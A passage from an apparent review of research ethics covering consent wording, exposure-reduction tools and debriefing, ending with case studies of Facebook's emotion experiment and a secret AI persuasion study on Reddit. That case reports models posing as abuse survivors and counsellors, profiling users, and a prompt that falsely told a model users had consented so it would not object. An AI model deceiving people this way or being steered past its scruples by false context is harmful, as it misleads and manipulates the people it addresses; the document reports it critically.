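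The second experiment had 300 workers and added a group whose form did not mention risk. Before and after reading the form, workers rated how strongly they agreed that they would feel distressed, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

| Consent form | Expected distress before | Expected distress after |
|---|---|---|
| Strong risk statement | 0.98 | 2.09 |
| Negligible risk | 0.68 | 1.19 |
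| No mention of risk | 1.18 | 1.43 |

The strong statement raised expectations of distress this time, but the average stayed below 3, the point at which people neither agree nor disagree. Some workers must have scored well above the average, so a few probably expected to be distressed. Participants may also have understated their expectations, since they had to agree not to take part if they expected to be distressed, and those who tended to present themselves in a good light reported lower expectations.

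All the workers in both experiments agreed to take part, whichever form they read. Stirling says risk statements protect the institution but doubts that they do much for participants. However, the listing was already tagged for explicit content, so the people most likely to refuse may never have opened it.

Only the third experiment measured actual harm. Two hundred people watched a six-minute gang rape scene from *The Accused*. All of them knew beforehand that the film showed a sexual assault, but only half read and heard that it might cause distress and intrusive memories. This is close to the comparison Howick asks for, because both groups knew the same things about the content and only the risk statement differed.

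On a scale from 6 to 24, average anxiety rose by more than 4 points after the film in both groups, from 10.1 to 14.4 among people who had received the risk statement and from 9.9 to 14.8 among those who had not. Based on the published figures, the statement seems to have raised anxiety after the film by about 1 point at most, and may not have raised it at all. A board worried about distress should therefore spend its time on what participants will see rather than on softening the form.

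The evidence on intrusive memories is less conclusive. After the film, participants read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever the film came to mind. Among those who reported at least one such memory, the 66 people given the risk statement averaged 10.2 and the 69 not given it averaged 8.0. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the figures are also compatible with the statement causing about six extra memories per person. Nobody followed the participants over the next week, so the experiment would have missed a delayed effect. Such an effect would have much longer to appear in an annotator who reads the statement once and then labels posts for two months.

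### Consent wording and annotation labels

A risk statement can change how people judge the material without changing their mood. Senn and Desmarais (2006), in *A new wrinkle on an old concern*, tested three consent forms for research on sexuality. The first described only the procedure. The second added that the slides might contain sexually explicit or violent content, and the third also warned that the images might upset some people. The researchers randomly assigned 135 female students to one of the forms and to slides of erotica, non-violent pornography or violent pornography. The students rated the slides on scales such as good to bad and kind to cruel.

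The forms did not affect the students' mood, but those who had read either warning rated the slides more negatively than those who had read only about the procedure. In a separate survey, 75 women answered questions about sex, and the form's wording affected neither their mood nor their answers. The longer forms also did not give participants a better idea of what the studies would involve.

Annotators judge material, as the women in the first study did, so a warning might also change their ratings of hate speech. This is only an inference, and one experiment with about 15 women for each combination of form and slides is weak evidence for it. But if it is right, the consent form is part of the measuring instrument, like the question annotators answer and the scale they use.

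A small shift in raters' judgments could change many labels. Suppose five people vote on a borderline post, and each has a 50 per cent chance of calling it hateful, so the majority also has a 50 per cent chance of doing so. If a warning raises each person's chance to 60 per cent, the majority's chance rises to 68 per cent. With 15 raters it rises to 79 per cent, because adding raters averages out their individual quirks but not a bias they all share.

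Nobody could spot this bias by looking at the finished dataset, because all the raters would have read the same form and might agree closely with one another. It would show up when someone combined datasets. For example, a classifier trained on labels from unwarned workers and tested on labels from warned ones would seem to miss mild insults, because the two groups of workers had applied different standards. Experiments that compare two groups are less vulnerable to this bias if both groups read the same warning. In Park and colleagues' test of a moderation tool, a warning that all 80 participants read could have raised everyone's severity ratings, but it couldn't by itself explain a difference between those who had the tool and those who did not.

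None of this justifies dropping the warning. Warned raters may have taken the warning as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted, or they may have read the posts more carefully, so there is no reason to assume that labels from unwarned raters are more accurate. A team should keep the form's wording the same throughout and publish the form with the data. If a review board asks for a change halfway through, the team can have some posts rated under both versions to measure the shift. If 250 workers read a brief form and 250 read a detailed one, the 500-worker project could reliably detect a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in workers' average ratings.

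### Whether anyone reads the form

A risk statement can have little effect on people who don't read it. In *Impact of Open Data Policies on Consent to Participate in Human Subjects*, 38 online participants were timed and spent an average of 26 seconds on a form of about 500 words. That is more than 1,100 words a minute, several times faster than most adults read. In the main study, 37 per cent of those whose form included a data-sharing policy said they remembered seeing it, but so did 34 per cent of those whose form had no such policy, so most of the apparent remembering may have been guesswork.

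In *Some researchers wear yellow pants, but even fewer participants read consent forms*, Douglas, McGorray and Ewell (2021) hid a sentence about yellow pants in different sections of a consent form and later asked participants to recall the colour of the pants. Participants were more likely to have read the sections on procedure and risks, which came first, than those on benefits and confidentiality. Even when the sentence was in an early section, fewer than 70 per cent recalled the colour. These studies took place in person, and recall fell when the researcher left the room. Crowdworkers never have a researcher in the room, so they may read even less.

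Some groups report reading much more. In *The Acceptability of Online Consent in a Self-Test Serosurvey of Responders*, 87 per cent of people who had worked on the West African Ebola outbreak said they had read all or most of the consent materials. The study tested them for signs of past infection, so they had a personal interest in it. Nobody checked their answers. Some who had not read everything still felt completely informed.

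An experiment that finds no effect is harder to interpret when many participants don't read the form. If a risk statement raised distress by half a standard deviation among people who read it, but only two in five read it, the average rise would be a fifth of a standard deviation. The experiment with 145 students would almost certainly have missed a rise that small. This is less of a problem for Stirling's results, because participants heard the risk statement as well as seeing it. However, the recording may have had its own effect. In a small pilot, people who heard the strong statement expected less distress than those who only read it (42 against 53 on a 100-point scale), possibly because the recording made them feel looked after.

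Better layout doesn't seem to get people to read or understand consent forms any better. In *Seeking Ways to Inform the Uninformed*, Perrault and Keating (2017) showed each of 547 people one of seven versions of a form, with changes such as wider spacing, bullet points, bold type and diagrams, and found no significant differences in reading or understanding.

Participants understand consent forms better when they are asked questions along the way. *Enhancing comprehension of online informed consent* reports an experiment in which 749 American adults each saw one of six forms. The two that went page by page, with questions along the way, were understood clearly better than the other four. A shorter form, simpler language and special formatting made no significant difference on their own. Only 39 per cent of participants said they had read the whole form, although the researchers had told them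 that the study was about consent forms. *Informed Consent for Online Research*, an earlier experiment with 576 people, also found that a highly interactive form was the best understood.

These findings support asking annotators a few questions about the content and the pay before they see the first post. If more workers take in the risk statement, more of them could also suffer a nocebo effect, but Stirling's third experiment suggests that any immediate increase in anxiety would be small. The effect on labels may be a bigger concern. Adding the questions halfway through a project could shift the ratings more than rewriting a paragraph most workers skip, so a team should have the questions in place before it collects the first label.

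## Reducing exposure and undoing its effects: experiments

Besides using warnings and consent forms, a research team can make harmful material less vivid, help people recover afterwards, correct false beliefs the material has caused, or use AI so that fewer people have to look at it. Most experiments on altering content simulate content moderation, which closely resembles annotation, so their results apply fairly directly to annotation.

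### Blurring, greyscale and cartoons

*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, by Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, reports Google's tests of greyscale and blurring on its own moderators. Moderators reviewed images from their real queues unaltered for two weeks, then in greyscale or blurred for two more. With greyscale, 76 moderators reported more positive emotion and still flagged the most violent images. With blurring, 37 moderators reported less positive emotion and found the blur irritating. Neither change reduced negative emotion. The gain from greyscale is uncertain because the study compared earlier weeks with later ones, and moderators may have felt better simply because their employer was trying to help.

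Blurring pictures also makes workers less accurate if they cannot remove the blur. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to classify nine pictures each, three pornographic, three violent and three safe. Some workers saw clear pictures, and others saw a medium or a strong blur. The rest started with a strong blur that they could lift with a slider, by clicking on small areas or by hovering the mouse over them. Judging from the published percentages, 30 to 38 people tried each version. Accuracy was about 12 percentage points lower with the medium blur than with clear pictures, and 27 points lower with the strong blur. Workers who could lift the blur were about as accurate as those who saw clear pictures, and no slower.

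Hovering gave the best results on exhaustion. Only 18 per cent of that group agreed that such work would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40 per cent of those who saw clear pictures and 51 per cent of those who had to click, perhaps because they had to do it so often. Workers with the slider reported more positive emotion than those who saw clear pictures. But workers' comfort and negative emotion did not differ significantly between versions, and with so many measures a few differences could arise by chance. Workers had also seen six disturbing pictures when they answered the exhaustion questions, which required them to imagine a whole job.

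Google's moderators disliked the blur even though they could also remove it by hovering. Hovering showed them the whole picture, whereas Das and colleagues' workers uncovered a small area at a time and could stop once they had seen enough. Two weeks of real reviewing would also reveal annoyances that viewing nine pictures doesn't.

Video is harder to soften without losing information. In *Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed ten short videos of car crashes, none showing injuries, to 280 Mechanical Turk workers in seven groups of 40. The table gives the number of negative emotions, out of ten, that rose significantly during the task, and the average score on 30 questions about details such as the weather and the number of cars.

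| Version | Negative emotions that rose | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original videos | 6 | 22.4 |
| Blurred | 5 | 18.0 |
| Greyscale | 6 | 21.1 |
| Cartoon rendering | 0 | 13.2 |
| Pleasant videos in between | 1 | 21.1 |
| Motivational text | 9 | 22.5 |
| Motivational videos | 6 | 22.9 |

Workers who saw the crashes as cartoons reported no significant rise in any negative emotion, but they answered fewer than half the questions correctly. Blurring reduced accuracy and barely changed the number of negative emotions that rose significantly. These counts compare each group only with its own earlier scores. An emotion can narrowly reach significance in one group and narrowly miss it in another, so the difference between six emotions and none probably overstates the benefit of cartoons.

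The motivational text told workers that their participation would help to reduce car accidents. This is similar to the suggestion that annotators might cope better if they remember that a correct label could spare someone else. The text didn't help in this experiment, and guilt, hostility and fear all rose in the group that read it. One result from 40 people doesn't rule the idea out, but a team shouldn't rely on this kind of message.

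Blurring only the disturbing part of a picture may keep more of the information. In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023), 103 of 107 participants could interpret a partly blurred picture, mainly from the areas left clear, and their negative feelings were about 26 per cent lower on average. A filter that turned a picture into a coloured drawing lowered them by 18 per cent, but the unfiltered picture had caused little distress, so the two figures can't be fairly compared. A filter that made a picture look like a painting seemed to add some unease.

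Lower accuracy can also offset the protection that blurring gives, because more people may have to view each picture. Suppose one person labels a clear picture correctly 90 per cent of the time and a blurred one 75 per cent of the time. To get back to about 90 per cent by majority vote, a team needs five people to view each blurred picture, which replaces one full exposure with five weaker ones. In practice, five people would probably fall short of 90 per cent, because a blur tends to hide the same detail from all of them.

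### Hiding targets and softening insults

Blurring a sentence makes it unreadable, so a tool for text has to change the words. HateBuffer, a tool by Park and colleagues, covers the target of a comment with a grey box and replaces insults with milder phrases written by a language model. In one comment blaming women for Korea's "downfall", it changed that word to "embarrassing moment".

The 80 participants moderated 100 comments, half of them hateful, in four groups of 20. The control group read the originals. One group saw comments with the targets hidden, and another saw the targets but with the insults softened. The last group had both changes and could click to reveal the original words. In the table, mood scores can range from −24 to +24, and higher fatigue scores mean more fatigue.

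| Group | Severity of hateful comments (1–5) | Change in mood | Change in fatigue | Accuracy | Hateful comments deleted | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 3.94 | −10.05 | +6.45 | 79% | 62% | 18.1 |
| Targets hidden | 3.56 | −7.95 | +3.95 | 75% | 54% | 18.1 |
| Insults softened | 3.66 | −10.15 | +5.55 | 80% | 67% | 26.1 |
| Both, with originals on request | 3.58 | −10.65 | +6.75 | 79% | 71% | 25.2 |

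All three groups with altered comments rated the hate as significantly less severe than the control group did. Accuracy, meaning agreement with the dataset's existing labels, did not decline. The differences in how many hateful comments people deleted were not statistically significant, though they look large. Mood fell and fatigue rose in every group, and the tool made no significant difference to either.

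Participants nevertheless thought the tool helped. Three quarters of those asked about the softened insults agreed that softening them had protected their wellbeing, and 45 per cent said the same of hiding the targets. In interviews with half of the participants, some said that hiding the target made attacks on their own group less hurtful. Others said that the changes kept hateful opinions from influencing them, or that having to click gave them time to prepare.

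Park and colleagues offer several explanations for the disagreement. People who read softened insults took about 40 per cent longer, so the longer exposure may have offset the milder wording. They also had to work out what the original probably said, which is tiring and may bring the insult to mind anyway. A session of about 20 minutes may be too short for any protection to show.

The scores loosely fit the explanation about time. Of the groups that saw altered comments, only the one with hidden targets took no longer than the control group, and it had the smallest fall in mood and the smallest rise in fatigue. But with 20 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference between two groups, about 0.9 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

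The interviews have weaknesses too. Each participant used only one version, so those who said that softened insults helped mostly had to imagine the session without them. Participants may also agree out of politeness when asked whether a feature "helped protect my mental well-being". They had more faith in the softened insults than in the hidden targets, although the mood scores, which are weak evidence, suggest the opposite.

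The interviews and the questionnaires may also have measured different things. A person can find each comment a little less shocking and still feel low after reading 50 of them. Nobody measured whether participants adopted hateful opinions, although participants described protection from this as one of the main benefits. The researchers could have tested this by asking participants about their attitudes to the targeted groups before the task and again a week later.

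For annotation, the lower severity ratings are a problem as well as a possible benefit. Participants rated milder text as milder, as careful raters should, but a team that wants to know how severe the original posts are would underestimate it by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. Hiding the target can also remove the evidence that a post is hate speech. One participant pointed out that blaming criminals for a country's embarrassment isn't hate speech, whereas blaming women is. Some people who had kept comments containing disguised slurs wanted to delete them after seeing the originals.

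Letting people reveal the original solves this, but many will choose to look. Half of the interviewed participants who had that option said they used it often because they felt responsible for judging correctly. Another participant revealed only two original insults because they found it less stressful not to look. A research team could offer annotators the same choice and record which version each one judged. Team members would still need to read some of the material first. Two of the researchers went through 600 comments to choose 100 for this experiment.

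### Breaks and pleasant images

The pleasant videos in Lee and colleagues' experiment seem to offer a better trade-off than blurring, since accuracy barely fell and only irritability rose significantly. Workers saw six clips of things like landscapes and baby animals, one before the first crash, one after every second crash and one at the end. They rated their mood just after the last clip, so the result may show only that people feel better immediately after watching a pleasant video. Nine other people used the pleasant videos and the cartoon versions in a three-day study, and three weeks later they reported no significant change in their daily lives or emotions.

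In a larger experiment with text, reported in *Awe Versus Aww* (2022), more than 300 experienced moderators judged 200 invented social media posts and saw pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during their breaks. The pictures did little good. Longer-serving moderators had more negative experiences, and the paper suggests that accumulated negative emotion cancelled most of the benefit.

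The two experiments differ so much that each result could be right for its own setting. A cute picture may distract a newcomer from a car crash but do nothing for someone who has read threats for years. The second experiment is closer to a long hate speech project, so a team running one shouldn't expect pictures to make up for heavy exposure.

The experiment with moderators tested what people looked at during a break, so these findings are not an argument against breaks themselves, which also interrupt the exposure. Park and colleagues cite a standard recommendation of a seven-and-a-half-minute break after 50 minutes of reviewing, and suggest adjusting it according to how much unaltered material people have seen. For a one-hour crowdwork task, that means a single break near the end, which a worker paid by the task has a reason to skip. The team could pay for the break and make the next batch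 of posts available only afterwards.

### Tetris after disturbing footage

Psychologists have tried using the computer game Tetris to prevent the unwanted memories that disturbing films cause. Players turn falling blocks in their minds to fit them together, which uses the same limited capacity for mental images as picturing a scene from the film. In theory, the game interferes with the visual part of the memory before it settles, or after a reminder has made it changeable again.

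*Computer Game Play Reduces Intrusive Memories of Experimental Trauma via Reconsolidation-Update Mechanisms* summarises several early experiments in which people who played Tetris during or soon after a film had fewer unwanted memories than people who did nothing or did a verbal task. In *Tetris and Word games lead to fewer intrusive memories*, Hagenaars, Holmes and colleagues (2017) found a benefit even when people played four days after the film. But word games worked at least as well in their experiment, which casts doubt on the idea that the task has to be visual.

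A more recent paper, *Effects on intrusive memories of playing Tetris* (van Schie, Kessler and Engelhard, 2026), found no such benefit. Ninety students watched a nine-minute film scene in which a man beats another to death with a fire extinguisher. Thirty then played Tetris for ten minutes, 30 played while deliberately recalling the worst moment, and 30 sat quietly. Over the next week they recorded an average of 3.6 unwanted memories each, with no significant difference between the groups. The researchers calculated that the data were five to six times more likely if the groups did not differ than if they did.

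Students who recalled the scene while playing found the memory less vivid and less unpleasant straight afterwards, but this didn't lead to fewer unwanted memories during the week. A mood rating at the end of a session is therefore a poor guide to what happens later. The same caution applies to most of the experiments on blurring.

van Schie and colleagues collected these data in 2016 and 2017 and published them about nine years later. If other experiments without a benefit have waited as long, or never appeared, the earlier literature looks better than it should. *Visuospatial Working Memory Tasks May Not Reduce the Intensity or Distress* raises the further doubt that the memories people still have may be just as upsetting.

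A team labelling violent video could reasonably test Tetris, since ten paid minutes each for 500 workers at $6 an hour would add $500 to the project's cost. *Preventing intrusive memories after trauma via a brief intervention* (Iyadurai, Blackwell and colleagues, 2017) tested a treatment in a hospital emergency department that began with a reminder of the trauma, followed by about 20 minutes of play, so offering the game alone would not reproduce it. There is less reason to expect a benefit after hateful text, which may stay with people as words or opinions rather than pictures.

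### Does debriefing remove false beliefs?

Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, tested whether debriefing corrects the false beliefs that misinformation studies can create. They debriefed some participants before asking about their beliefs and others afterwards, while a comparison group saw no misinformation. The first two experiments, on COVID-19 vaccines and election fraud, had 1,827 participants.

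Reading misinformation about vaccines raised hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points relative to the comparison group. Among people who also received a standard debriefing, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher. The 5.9-point difference was not statistically significant, so the debriefing could have removed anywhere from none to almost all of the effect. The evidence that some of the effect remained is stronger. Standard debriefings worked better for harmless myths, which people have less reason to defend, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions north and south of the equator.

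Clayton and colleagues then designed a stronger debriefing. Immediately after answering the questions about their beliefs, participants read a detailed correction and then had to click a button to affirm that they knew they had seen false information for research purposes. In two experiments with 2,789 and 1,983 people, this improved the accuracy of their beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no detectable effect.

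The improvement is so large that some of it may be compliance. Someone who has clicked "I affirm" next to a statement that there is no evidence for a claim would find it hard to endorse the claim a moment later. The researchers want to know how sincere and lasting the change is. They also can't tell how much of it comes from the correction and how much from clicking the button, although debriefing early without the other changes had worked only for Democrats.

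Greene and Murphy (2023), in *Debriefing works*, provide better evidence from Ireland on how long the effects of debriefing last. They contacted people a week after a study in which each had read two invented news stories about COVID-19. In the original debriefing, the researchers had shown each story again, said they had made it up, and given the facts. Among the 1,547 people in the final sample, false memories of the invented events fell from 12 per cent to about 7 per cent, and the average rating of how true the stories were fell from 29 to 21 out of 100. People who had read a false story and its correction were no more likely to plan to act on the story than people who had never seen it.

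The researchers debriefed every participant because they were unwilling to leave misinformation uncorrected during a pandemic. They could still compare stories that participants had seen before with stories new to them. Participants rated the corrected stories as slightly less true than the new ones (19 versus 22), but more often thought they remembered the events. Among those who had read the vaccine story before, 7 per cent falsely remembered the events in it, compared with 2 per cent of those who had not. Debriefing seems better at removing belief in a story than at removing the feeling that it is familiar.

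One particularly persistent story claimed that the programmers of Ireland's contact-tracing app had worked for Cambridge Analytica, a company notorious for misusing personal data. About 22 per cent of people still believed it after a second debriefing. These results may also overstate how well debriefing works, since only 37 per cent of the people who completed the original study are in the final sample, and those who trust researchers are probably more willing to come back. The people who returned also knew that these researchers had deceived them before. They did not get better at telling memories of real stories from memories of invented ones, so they may have become more cautious in general rather than more discerning.

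Experiments on personal memories show the same difference between belief and memory. In *Unringing the bell*, researchers suggested to participants that they had experienced an event that never happened. Before the debriefing, 52 per cent believed it had happened, compared with 7 per cent straight afterwards and 8 per cent three days later. False memories of the event were less common and fell more slowly, from 14 per cent to 11 and then 6. In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, 20 people watched doctored videos of things they had supposedly done. Debriefing removed the false beliefs but only some of the false memories. It would probably have similar effects in studies that show people AI-generated video of themselves or of public events.

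Greene and Murphy cite a follow-up six months later in which people who had received a specific correction were less likely to misremember the story than people new to the study. The corrections with lasting effects all addressed the particular false claim. But according to a review the pair cite, fewer than a quarter of misinformation papers published over six years reported giving such a correction.

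These experiments cover only people who reached the debriefing, so they don't show what happens to those who leave before it. Correcting each claim as soon as participants have answered the questions about it would reach more of the people who leave early. In a study of how beliefs develop over a week, such early corrections would distort the results, so the consent form could instead ask participants for permission to send them the correction if they drop out.

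A debriefing can do less to relieve distress in annotators than in film viewers. Van Schie and colleagues could show their students how the filmmakers had created the worst scenes with latex dolls and visual effects, but annotators who see a real threat can't be told it was staged.

### Using AI so that fewer people look

The surest way to protect people from harmful content is not to show it to them. A language model can label training data, as in Hakimi and colleagues' study. It can also sort posts by target and severity before anyone reads them, so workers can decline to read threats, or attacks on their own religion, and still do the rest of the task.

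Using a model only to find hateful posts protects people much less. Suppose a team needs 500 hateful examples from a site where one post in 20 is hateful. Without a model, people would have to read about 10,000 posts. If a model picks out likely candidates and half of them are hateful, people read only 1,000. They still read 500 hateful posts, and now half of what they read is hateful. Park and colleagues cite evidence that commercial moderators often prefer a few severe cases to a large volume of mildly offensive ones, so some workers may like this arrangement. Others may need the harmless posts as a rest, and the team could put some back.

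A team that keeps the model's labels has to check them, and a small check can miss the errors that matter most. If people examine 300 randomly chosen labels and find no mistakes, the overall error rate is probably below 1 per cent. But if one post in 1,000 contains a new coded insult that the model always misses, there is about a 74 per cent chance that none of the 300 will include it. To find such insults, the team would need people who know them to look through posts the model marked as harmless. This adds some exposure, although most of those posts will be harmless.

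Platforms have relied on human moderators more than discussions of automation suggest. Park and colleagues report that in 2024, human moderators handled 99.75 per cent of the more than two million hateful posts that X removed. This figure reflects how one company divided the work at the time and doesn't measure what a model could do. Language models have also improved a good deal since then.

But better models won't settle disagreements between people. In a well-known test of toxicity detection, a model seemed to rank a toxic comment above a harmless one 95 per cent of the time. Park and colleagues describe a reanalysis that adjusted for how inconsistently people label the same comments, which lowered the figure to 73 per cent. If Muslims and non-Muslims disagree about whether a post is hateful, a model can predict what each group would say, but someone still has to ask members of both groups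 to check the prediction.

Other studies set out to measure people's reactions. Park and colleagues could use a language model to soften insults, but they needed 80 people to find out whether softened insults are easier to read. A model's answers to a mood questionnaire would reflect what it had learned about how people usually respond, but most of the surprises in these experiments came from people who responded differently than the researchers expected.

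AI can still reduce exposure in such a study by helping researchers choose material. If the team with 500 workers wants to compare how people on the left and right judge hate speech, a model could sort all 10,000 posts by target and type of insult. The team could then pick 20 posts that cover the range and ask everyone to rate those. Each worker would read 20 hateful posts instead of 100.

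## Field studies with and without consent: three cases

Warnings, consent forms and debriefings all require telling people that they are in a study. Some researchers have not told them, because they wanted to see how people behave online when they don't know they are being studied. Facebook did this in 2012, and a team linked to the University of Zurich did it on Reddit in 2024 and 2025. A third team ran a similar experiment on X, formerly Twitter, with people who had agreed to take part.

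A case report can prove that something is possible, such as researchers disregarding an ethics committee's advice. It can't show how often this happens, because studies that stay secret never become cases. Much of what outsiders know about a scandal also comes from people who are defending themselves or accusing someone else.

### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to test whether emotions spread between users. Its software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. The software then hid some positive posts by friends from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Each of these posts had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being left out of the feed on a given visit, although users could still find it on the friend's page.

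Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who had worked on the paper at Cornell University. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* reported that people who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative ones, a difference of about one word in a thousand.

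The small average effect is reassuring about typical users, but it doesn't show that the most vulnerable were unharmed. Facebook selected people by user ID, so it did not screen out anyone with depression. It also counted words in posts instead of asking people how they felt, so it could have missed people who felt worse and posted nothing.

Users had accepted Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts, and the paper treated this as informed consent. But the policy did not describe the experiment or its risks, and users could not withdraw from a study they did not know about.

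Cornell's review board did not assess the experiment itself. It concluded that Facebook had run the study independently and that the Cornell researchers had seen only results, never identifiable data about individuals, so they were not directly engaged in research on human subjects. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule. Kaushik and colleagues found a similar gap in crowdwork when one group collects data and another analyses it.

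After a public outcry, the journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, published an expression of concern but did not retract the paper. The journal's editor accepted that Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule, but worried that the company's methods had not fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, Facebook defended the experiment's purpose but later admitted that it had conducted it in the wrong way.

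### AI accounts on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anyone whose view shifts can award the commenter a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, the Zurich team used language models to write replies and posted them from accounts that looked like those of ordinary users. The forum's moderators put the total at about 1,700 comments, according to Ho's *Washington Post* article, *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*.

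The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to the moderators' statement in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces a comment in which an account posing as a male survivor of statutory rape said he had been targeted at 15 and was not especially traumatised. A real survivor reading the thread might have compared his own reaction with this invented one.

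Such inventions were common. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed an archive of 1,532 of the comments and found that 43 per cent claimed an identity or personal experience. The team's planned instructions, which Willison quotes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, prohibited lying about facts and real events but allowed the model to make up a persona and a past. That distinction is hard to defend, because on a forum where people argue from experience, a personal history is a fact that readers rely on and can't check.

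For some replies, another model first read the person's posting history and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the prompt for this step, which said that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", so the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. None of the users had done so. The researchers presumably wanted to stop the model from refusing. If so, they foresaw the objection to profiling people without consent and gave the model false information to get around it.

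### What the ethics committee advised

The Ethics Committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the plan in April 2024, as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. A university spokeswoman gave the committee's opinion to the publication behind Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The committee considered the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to:

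- justify the chosen approach better;
- inform participants as much as possible;
- comply fully with the platform's rules.

The researchers did not have to follow the committee's advice because its assessments are only recommendations. An American board under the Common Rule, by contrast, can withhold approval. The forum bans undisclosed AI and Reddit bans misleading impersonation, so the team plainly disregarded the third recommendation.

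The researchers described the review differently. According to Ho, they said the committee had approved their approach and acknowledged that prior consent was impractical. A committee could accept that prior consent was impractical and still want the team to tell people as much as possible, perhaps afterwards. The claim of approval is much harder to reconcile with the advice to follow the platform's rules.

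The committee may also have reviewed a different experiment from the one the team ran. According to The Decoder, the moderators complained that the team had switched to personalised arguments without another ethics review. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, says that posing as a trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category. She adds that, as a committee member, she might not have foreseen it. A committee that asked to see the model's instructions would have had a better chance of foreseeing it, provided the team had already written them.

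Users had no way to consent to the experiment or withdraw from it. The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Someone who had confided in a fake survivor in November could therefore have waited five months to find out, or never found out if they missed the announcement. Hurst says researchers who do not get consent must explain what they did as soon as possible and let people refuse the use of their data. A public post nearly six weeks after the end of the study does not meet that standard.

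### The researchers' defence and its critics

The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. Earlier experiments on persuasion by AI had used artificial settings, often with paid participants. They said that people who have agreed to take part can't show how users behave when they don't know anyone is trying to persuade them, which is the situation a malicious operator would exploit. They also pointed out that people come to r/changemyview to hear arguments against their views.

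That last point has some force, since users there expect to be contradicted and are not harmed by it. But they had asked for arguments from other people, and had not agreed to read invented testimony about rape or to have a model used to infer their ethnicity from their old posts.

The team also said it had read every comment before posting it. In a reply quoted by the AI Incident Database, it said none of them advocated harmful positions. The Decoder reports, however, that one account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. Either the team did not consider this argument harmful or its checks failed.

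Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. The moderators replied that researchers could study persuasion without experimenting on people without their consent. They cited work by OpenAI that used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. This method is safer, but researchers can answer a narrower range of questions with it because they can't learn from an old thread how its author would have replied to a machine.

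Some critics did not reject deception outright. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that a study's high social value can justify deception, but that researchers should involve the communities they study when planning the research. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, felt violated by the experiment but thought the researchers meant well and were right about the dangers of AI.

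Secrecy did not make the results trustworthy either. The team reported that its AI replies succeeded 17 or 18 per cent of the time in the two best conditions, compared with about 3 per cent for human users. But the accounts received 137 deltas for about 1,700 comments, or 8 per cent, so the higher rates must leave many comments out. Willison's more basic objection is that the models could invent a life story to suit each argument. The experiment may have shown that lying about oneself helps win debates, whether a person or a machine does it. A delta also records only what someone was willing to concede in public that day. The researchers could not send a questionnaire a month later because the participants didn't know they were in a study.

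### What followed

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the university and the research team. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be out of proportion to the value of the findings. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before they began.

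The moderators wanted the results to stay unpublished because, they argued, publication would encourage others to intrude on communities in the same way (quoted in BroBible's *Researchers Facing Possible Legal Action After Performing Unauthorized AI Experiment*). The researchers eventually apologised and decided not to publish. The main figures had already circulated in a draft, so the decision denied the team a publication while withholding little from the public.

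The university later said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the Reddit study only afterwards. According to Swissinfo, it therefore held the researchers responsible and said that none of its staff or students were working on the project at the time. The canton's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling, but first had to establish whether to investigate the university or individuals. If the university's account is right, even a binding decision by its ethics committee might have done little to restrain someone who no longer worked there. A committee can reduce this risk by making its approval lapse when the lead researcher leaves, and by telling the platform that the approval has lapsed.

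### Duties to online communities

The university's claim of minimal risk seems to concern harm to individual readers of the AI comments. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, was worried about the forum as a whole. She asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Losing that trust can also harm members who never read an AI comment.

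The researchers called their activity negligible, at 10 to 15 posts a day on a forum that receives about 7,000. That is a reasonable answer to a complaint about clutter, but a member who reads a stranger's account of abuse still can't tell whether it is one of the 15. Nobody appears to have measured the damage to trust. Researchers could compare how often members posted and awarded deltas before and after the announcement, and check the change against similar forums.

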